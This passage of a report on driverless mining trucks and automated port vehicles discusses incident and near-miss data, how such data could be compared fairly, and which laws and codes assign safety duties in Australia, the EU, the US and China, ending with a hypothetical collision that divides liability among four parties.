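The definition of a near miss matters even more. At Jimblebar, the study recorded 135 cases in which a driverless truck detected a possible collision, or about 271 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate. The trucks are very unlikely to differ that much in safety, so Rio Tinto presumably counts only much closer encounters.

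Such low rates are also based on very few events. At Rio Tinto's rate, a fleet of 200 driverless trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would have about one near miss every three years. If managers counted a second, borderline case in that period, the rate would double.

### What regulators publish

Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. The Jimblebar mine alone recorded 432 incidents in five years, because its own database includes many events that mines do not have to report. In 18 of the 53 cases, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, a vehicle with a driver entered the path reserved for a driverless truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. Another ten involved a loss of traction. The summaries help to identify what goes wrong, but they do not include the operating hours needed to calculate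 incident rates.

Some of the incidents should not count against automation. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a ramp, and a tyre exploded, damaging the deck and cab. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest this is better described as a serious incident that automation avoided, since a driver might otherwise have been in the cab.

More recent publications have the same gap. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, a special edition on reportable incidents, warns that mines have to notify the regulator of vehicle incidents "too frequently". Its examples include a light vehicle that ran into the back of a road train and another that rolled over on a haul road. The edition gives no rates and does not separate driverless machines from driven ones.

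In the United States, Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injury and near-miss records from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. The records they found under "automation" concerned equipment such as conveyors and ventilation doors. Driverless trucks may have been safe, or US mines may have used very few of them, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many hours the trucks ran.

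### Deaths

A brief English-language search of web pages and news found no confirmed death involving a driverless haul truck. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred. More than half of the driverless haul trucks in GlobalData's 2025 count were in China, where a death might be reported only in Chinese, if at all. The search did not cover AGVs, so it does not show whether they have been involved in deaths at ports.

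Reports of deaths at large mines do not always make clear whether the truck involved was driverless. On 24 July 2026, a passenger in a light vehicle died in a collision with a haul truck at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) states that the haul truck's driver was uninjured, so the truck was not driverless. KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine* reports that an employee died in a haul-truck accident at the Arizona mine, but not whether the truck had a driver.

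Some known accidents with driverless trucks could have killed anyone in the truck's path. In 2026, a driverless truck at the Centinela mine in Chile left the road and fell down a drop after its communications link was interrupted. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that nobody was hurt and that investigators had not established whether the interruption caused the fall.

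People disagree about whether an accident with nobody nearby should count as a safety incident. A mine can reasonably treat a collision between two unoccupied vehicles as property damage. Pascoe and colleagues argue that if the controls failed when nobody was there, they could also fail when someone is. Both positions have merit, and a mine could record actual and potential harm separately.

Deaths are also too rare to be a useful way of comparing sites over a few years. Western Australia had five fatal haul-truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, or about one every two and a half years across the state. Most mines would go many years without one, whether or not their trucks had drivers.

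### Injuries and productivity at terminals

Independent comparisons of injuries at automated and conventional terminals are even harder to find than those for mines. The announcements by Felixstowe, ABB and Huawei do not provide one.

Even a published injury count would need careful interpretation, because automation changes how many people are at risk. Suppose 500 people work among the vehicles at a terminal and ten are injured each year. After automation, 150 people work there and four are injured each year. The terminal could truthfully report 60 per cent fewer injuries, even though the annual risk for each remaining worker, such as a member of a lashing crew, had risen from 2 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

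The productivity gains reported at Qingdao and Xiamen come from comparing new software with the planning methods it replaced, so they do not show whether driverless terminals outperform conventional ones. To find that out, an independent body would need to compare both kinds of terminal on container moves per crane hour, the time ships spend at the quay and the full cost per container. A terminal can do better on one measure and worse on another. If it saves enough on wages, for example, it can be cheaper to run despite slower cranes, which suits its owner more than the shipping lines.

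A fair comparison would also have to use terminals of similar age. Many automated terminals are new, with wider roads and larger cranes than older ports, which would improve performance even if the vehicles had drivers.

### What a fair comparison would need

Mines and ports could collect most of the missing data with equipment they already have:

| Data | What to record | Problem it would solve |
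|---|---|---|
| Hours run | Hours for driven and driverless vehicles separately, with the weather and type of road | A fleet that parks in storms looks safer than one that keeps working |
| People exposed | Hours that people spend in cabs, in other vehicles and on foot near the machines | Fewer injuries may only mean fewer workers |
| Near misses | Encounters closer than a set distance and faster than a set speed | Companies' definitions can differ by a factor of a thousand |
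| Severity | The actual harm and the worst likely harm | A drift out of lane counts the same as a collision |
| Interventions | Every stop, override and rescue by a person, and the reason for it | Staff may be preventing incidents that the software would have caused |

Driverless and driven vehicles need the same measuring equipment. If a mine records every lane breach by its driverless trucks, it should use satellite trackers to record breaches by its driven trucks, using the same test. Someone who does not know whether the truck had a driver should then judge how severe each incident could have been.

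The comparison should start several years before the changeover and include similar sites that keep their drivers. If incidents fall by half at the automated mine and by 40 per cent at the others over the same years, most of the improvement probably has a cause other than automation. Regulators could require every incident report to state whether each machine had a driver, and publish the hours that driven and driverless machines ran.

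## Which laws apply and who is responsible

Few laws mention driverless haul trucks or AGVs. Most impose general duties to keep people safe at work, which apply whether or not a machine has a driver. Regulators explain those duties in codes and guidelines, and the most influential for driverless mines is Western Australia's 2015 code of practice.

### How the Western Australian code divides the work

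The state wrote its code because the mine-safety Act of 1994 did not specifically cover autonomous systems, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Autonomous safety code a world first*. The code divides everyone involved into system builders, who design, make, import, supply or install the system, and system operators, who use it and include the mine's contractors and maintainers.

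| Stage | System builder | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Judges whether the components suit the site and each other | Writes the proposal and carries out the first site risk assessment, with the builder taking part |
| Design | Chooses the standards that the system will meet, and sets requirements for equipment the mine supplies | Adds the builder's information to its own safety plan |
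| Introduction | Supplies instructions and evidence of certification-type tests | Consults workers, trains everyone on site and writes the procedures |
| Later changes | Explains how custom-made parts may affect the rest | Seeks advice if anyone modifies the system after commissioning |
| Incidents | Helps the mine prevent a repeat | Records, reports and investigates them |

A company that integrates other firms' products would count as a builder, as would a mine that develops its own system. The Department of Mines and Petroleum accepts that sites may divide the duties differently if the parties agree on the division and define it.

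Most of these duties are recommendations. The code uses "must" for existing legal requirements and "should" for advice, so a mine doesn't break the law just by not following the advice. But a court can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and what precautions were reasonably practicable. A mine that chose another method would have to show that its method was at least as safe. Inspectors can also refer to the code when they order a mine to improve or stop work.

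The code excludes remote operations centres, drones, machines under purely remote control, underground coal mines and machines on rails, such as trains. Trains come under separate rail safety law instead. However, an appendix to the code gives trains that are loading or unloading as an example of mobile autonomy, so the limits of the rail exclusion are unclear.

Leaving out remote operations centres is harder to justify. One of the code's risk scenarios is a person restarting a vehicle remotely without knowing enough about its surroundings. That person may well be in a control room in Perth, which the code doesn't cover. The company still has a general duty to run the control room safely, but the code gives no specific guidance on how to do so.

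Under the code, a mine should report a driverless machine that starts before the "all clear" or fails to stop on command, even if nobody is hurt. It does not have to report one that fails to start.

### The unfinished review

Western Australia replaced the safety parts of its 1994 mining law on 31 March 2022, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Minerals safety*. WorkSafe WA says that codes approved under the old Act remain in effect as if the minister had approved them under the new one. The 2015 code therefore keeps its legal force, although its text still cites the old Act.

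In about 2024, the state's chief inspector of mines, Martin Ralph, told Australia's Mining Monthly that a review was under way to update the code for the new legislation and changes in technology. The review does not appear to have produced a new version. The state's traffic code, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), came out in August 2026 and still refers readers to the 2015 code for details on driverless machines.

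The process is slow. According to WorkSafe WA, a minister can approve a code only after consultation between unions and employers' organisations. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) records members' complaints about lengthy approvals and the state's plan to recruit three officers to write mining guidance. The committee also heard an update on draft codes, but the communiqué doesn't name them.

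### What the 2026 traffic code adds

The traffic code has a short section on driverless machines. It adds water carts and road trains to the list of examples and describes some risks more specifically than the older code did, including overwatered roads and reaching and recovering a stopped vehicle. A mine that wants to automate has to notify the regulator of a high-risk mining activity and show that its safety system can manage the change.

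Two of the code's general provisions may have more effect than this section. Under the first, vehicles should stay further apart than the measured stopping distance of the worst vehicle in the worst conditions, meaning fully loaded, downhill, on a wet road and with bald tyres. For the truck in the earlier braking example, this would mean planning for the slippery descent even when the road is dry. Under the second, mines must consider collision-avoidance technology for their vehicles or give reasons for leaving it out.

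Other provisions assume that every vehicle has a driver. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety advises mines to prevent vehicles from moving when the operator's seat is empty, and to have a competent operator in control whenever the engine is running. Taken literally, this advice would stop every driverless truck in the state. The department presumably doesn't intend that, but a supervisor who has to apply both codes would benefit from a sentence saying which one prevails.

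### New South Wales and Queensland

New South Wales relies on a 2020 guideline in which the NSW Resources Regulator states that any increase in risk to workers from automation is unacceptable, whatever the reason for automating. The law behind the guideline requires mines to review their safety controls before any change, and the regulator applies this to software as well as hardware. Mines must also notify the regulator if they lose control of heavy earthmoving machinery that operates remotely or autonomously. This is one of the few legal duties in Australia that mention such machines directly.

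Since 1 July 2026, New South Wales has required businesses to follow every code of practice that a minister has approved, or manage the risk in another way that is at least as safe. Mondaq's *Codes Of Practice Now Mandatory In New South Wales* explains that failure to do so now carries its own penalty, so the authorities can act before anyone is injured. But this change doesn't make the document on driverless mining plant binding, because it is a guideline.

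At the same time, union officials with entry permits gained the power to inspect digital work systems if they suspect a safety breach, according to LegalVision's *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (2026). A dispatch system that sends work to people as well as machines could plausibly count as a digital work system, in which case an official could ask to see how it assigns the work.

Queensland has relied on general duties for its driverless coal mines. After a truck at Goonyella reversed into an excavator when communications returned, the chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told Australia's Mining Monthly that operators had to develop systems suited to their own circumstances. They were also responsible for working with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection. The regulator then audits what the mines have put in place.

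General duties can still lead to heavy penalties. In May 2026, a court fined Mastermyne Crinum Operations A$7 million over a fatal roof collapse in an underground Queensland mine. The company was the first to be convicted of industrial manslaughter under the state's coal-mining safety Act. Mondaq's *Safety Update* (2026) notes that it has appealed. The same Act applies to driverless machines, although the case did not involve any.

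### General duties or specific rules

Regulators and unions disagree about whether general duties are enough. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, told a conference that a risk-based approach without detailed rules would let autonomous systems continue to develop. In response to Goonyella, Jason Hill, a safety representative of the Mining and Energy Union in Queensland, called for the state's coal-mining law to be updated and for clear guidelines on starting machines remotely, on or off the site. Australia's Mining Monthly quotes both men, though they were not debating each other.

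The traffic code's advice about empty seats supports O'Loughlin's case. It made sense only for vehicles with drivers, and a binding rule of that kind could have delayed driverless trucks for years. Mines also differ in their slopes, weather and machines, so a fixed distance could be excessive at one mine and dangerous at another. A general duty can also become stricter without any change in the law, because as better sensors become affordable, mine operators find it harder to argue that installing them isn't reasonably practicable. O'Loughlin also favours mining with nobody in the pit, and rules that slowed automation would keep people near the machines for longer.

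Hill can point out that restarting a truck after an outage is no longer a new or unusual hazard. Western Australia's code listed remote restarts as a risk in 2015, but two operators there narrowly escaped in 2019 when trucks moved off during a recovery, and the Goonyella collision followed. Listing a risk doesn't give a controller instructions for handling it. General duties also leave the company that would pay for a precaution to judge first whether it is reasonably practicable. Wilpinjong, for example, judged automatic collision avoidance not reasonably practicable until after its collision. A controller could cite a clear rule when a supervisor wants the trucks moving again.

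Hill also said that no vehicle should operate while a mine worker is on the ground in the area. Many mines already have such a rule if "area" means a marked work area, but if it means the whole autonomous operating zone, one mechanic on foot could stop every truck in the pit.

The two positions are compatible on restarts. A law could require a mine to confirm where everyone is before any driverless machine moves after an outage, but let the mine choose between radios, tags or cameras. The New South Wales formula would leave room for new technology because it requires a business to follow the code or do something at least as safe. Hill's case is strongest for narrow rules like this about a known hazard, while O'Loughlin's is strongest for matters that still vary from site to site.

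### Ports in the European Union

Three kinds of law apply to an automated terminal in the EU. Workplace law requires the employer to assess risks and provide safe equipment. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to design a safe machine and prove that it is safe before selling it. The AI Act adds duties for developers and users of certain AI systems, depending on what the system is for.

The new Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers software that performs a safety function, and it requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that alerts a person to dangerous situations and lets that person stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, before starting it remotely. That comes close to the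 rule Hill wants, although it governs how manufacturers design the machines, not how terminals use them day to day. Most of today's AGVs will fall outside the regulation because it covers only machines that reach the market after it takes effect.

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. There are two main ways for terminal software to count as high-risk. It can have one of the uses that the Act lists, or it can be a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale. An amendment in 2026 postponed the duties to different dates for the two groups:

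| Software | Likely status | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Planning engine that solves a conventional optimisation model | Probably not AI under the Act | None |
| Learned dispatcher that assigns jobs only to driverless vehicles | AI, but normally not high-risk | None |
| AI that assigns jobs to human drivers according to their past behaviour | High-risk, as a tool for managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
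| Learned detector that decides whether a vehicle brakes | High-risk if machinery law requires an independent assessment | 2 August 2028, unless machinery law replaces these duties |

The second row has an exception. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, even if its main purpose is something else. If a learned dispatcher were the only thing keeping vehicles out of an occupied work area, a regulator could reasonably call it a safety component. A terminal with an independent safety layer would have a good argument that its dispatcher is not one. The Act also lists safety components used in managing road traffic, but private roads inside a terminal fit that category poorly.

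Two points in the last row are uncertain. First, machinery law requires an independent assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but it is unclear whether this covers a detector whose network stays fixed after training. A supplier might argue that such a detector no longer evolves, while a regulator might answer that the phrase refers to the training. Second, it is unclear which law will contain the AI duties. In May 2026, the EU's negotiators announced an agreement to remove machinery from the AI Act's direct application and let the European Commission add equivalent requirements to machinery law. Suppliers should check the final text of both laws before they plan around August 2028.

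### The United States and China

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration has no separate rules for driverless haul trucks. Its most relevant recent rule, in force since 2024, requires surface mines to have a written safety programme for mobile equipment. The programme must set out how the mine will identify hazards, maintain equipment, train miners and evaluate new technology that could improve safety. The mine must update the programme when its equipment changes, which would include introducing driverless trucks.

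Older US mine rules are hard to apply to driverless vehicles. One requires equipment operators to maintain control of moving vehicles and to match their speed to the road. Without a driver, that duty could fall on the controller or on nobody. This uncertainty matters less for penalties than it might elsewhere, because the federal Mine Act makes the company that runs a mine liable for violations without proof of fault. At ports, a different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, applies its marine terminal rules and a general duty to remove recognised hazards.

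China's Work Safety Law covers mines and ports. A company that adopts new technology or equipment must understand its safety characteristics, take effective precautions and give its workers special training. The law makes the person in overall charge of the company primarily responsible for safety. Workers may stop work in an emergency that directly threatens someone's life or health, and the company may not cut their pay or dismiss them for it. This protection could make a controller less hesitant to halt a fleet.

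Chinese policy also promotes automation. In 2024, guidance from seven government departments set a target for smart equipment or robots to do at least 30 per cent of dangerous and heavy jobs at coal mines, and 20 per cent at other mines, by 2026. Such a target can reduce the number of people in danger, but it also gives managers a reason to automate before their roads and procedures are ready.

The Port Law requires terminal operators to follow the Work Safety Law and the transport ministry's port safety rules. Under the ministry's 2023 guide for self-driving transport services, which applies to public roads, freight trucks should generally have a safety operator on board. The guide does not cover trucks that stay inside the terminal, but it may cover those that cross a public road to reach a neighbouring yard.

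### What dockworkers' contracts restrict

On the US East and Gulf coasts, a labour contract limits automation more than safety law does. The contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, runs until 30 September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning equipment that works without any human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment only after the two sides agree on staffing and workforce protections.

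These terms protect jobs by setting how many people work with a machine. They don't set how far away it must detect a pedestrian or how quickly it must stop, so an employer could meet every staffing requirement and still have an unsafe crane. The contract would also bar a terminal from using driverless vehicles even if it had an excellent safety case for them. Crane pooling like ABB's, in which one operator supervises several cranes, would probably need the union's agreement even if tests showed that it was safe.

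Staffing terms can still affect safety. A rule requiring one operator per crane leaves someone free to respond at each crane when swell disturbs several at once. But the rule exposes operators to moving machines if it keeps them on the quay when they could work from an office. The contract doesn't require anyone to measure either effect.

The West Coast contract separates jobs from safety more clearly. Since 2008 it has allowed employers to automate in exchange for terms on jobs and training. Safety rules are in a separate document, the Pacific Coast Marine Safety Code, and dockworkers may refuse a task that they believe in good faith would immediately endanger them. That right can protect someone lashing containers near an automated crane, whatever the two sides have agreed about the number of jobs.

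### One collision and four parties

Suppose a vendor updates the planning engine at a driverless mine in Western Australia. After the update, a closed area without an end time reopens at the end of the shift instead of staying closed until someone reopens it. The vendor made this change because forgotten closures had been reducing its customers' production, and mentions it in one line of its release notes, under "minor changes".

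An integrator installs the update and confirms that trucks still receive jobs and follow their routes, but doesn't test closures. The mine's manager approves the update as routine, without a new risk assessment. At 6 pm the closure around a road crew lapses. The control-room screen shows a message that an area has reopened, and the controller acknowledges it along with about 40 others. The dispatcher sends a truck down the road, where it hits the crew's parked vehicle and injures a worker. The safety layer doesn't intervene, because it uses the same list of closures as the dispatcher.

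All four parties have duties under the state's safety law:

| Party | Duty | What it failed to do | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Design and supply a safe product, and pass on safety information | Treat a change to closures as a safety matter | The release notes disclosed the change |
| Integrator | Install and commission the system safely | Test whether closed areas stayed closed | The vendor had called the change minor |
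| Mine operator | Protect everyone at the mine, so far as is reasonably practicable | Assess the update before using it | It relied on two specialist companies |
| Controller | Take reasonable care and follow reasonable instructions | Notice one message | Nobody had explained the new behaviour, and there were too many messages |

Several people can have the same duty at the same time, according to the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety. A company can't transfer its duty by contract. A clause may make the integrator pay for accidents, but it doesn't relieve the mining company of its own duty. What each party must do depends partly on how much it can control.

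The mine operator would probably have the most difficulty defending itself, because it controlled the site, knew that crews relied on closures, and could have tested the update on an empty road first. The vendor's position is also weak, because it chose a default that favoured production over safety and labelled the change misleadingly. The vendor might argue that software alone is not "plant", the legal term for machinery and its components. A court would have to decide that, but the argument is less convincing for software that directs haul trucks. If the mine's own engineers had changed the setting, the mine would have taken on the designer's duties for that modification.

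The integrator's liability depends on the scope of its work. If it had agreed to commission the whole system, leaving out closures was a serious omission. If it had only agreed to copy the files onto a server, the mine would bear more of the blame for not arranging the missing test. The parties should agree on the scope in writing before the first update, because they may later disagree about what it included.

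The controller probably met the duty of reasonable care, even though they made the last mistake before the collision and are easy to blame for it. Few people would pick out one harmless-looking message among 40. The conclusion would change if the mine had trained the controller to call the crew whenever an area reopened, and the controller had ignored that instruction.

Senior managers may also be held personally responsible. In 2026, New Zealand's High Court upheld the conviction of Tony Gibson, a former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, for failing to exercise due diligence over safety. According to Mondaq, the court held that executives need to understand how people actually do the work and can't rely only on assurances that systems function. The judgment doesn't bind Australian courts, but Western Australia also places a due-diligence duty on company officers. A director of the mine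 would want to show that someone had checked how the mine approved software updates, not just that a procedure existed.

The same collision would have different legal consequences elsewhere. In the EU, a company can become a machine's legal manufacturer if it changes the software in a way the original manufacturer had not planned and creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. Here the vendor made the change, so it would be responsible for its own design if the software was part of the machine's safety functions. In the United States, an inspector could cite the mine without proving fault, and could also cite an integrator that had worked there as a contractor. Mine-safety law would be harder to apply to a vendor that had only sent the update from an office in another state, and the injured worker might have to sue the vendor instead.
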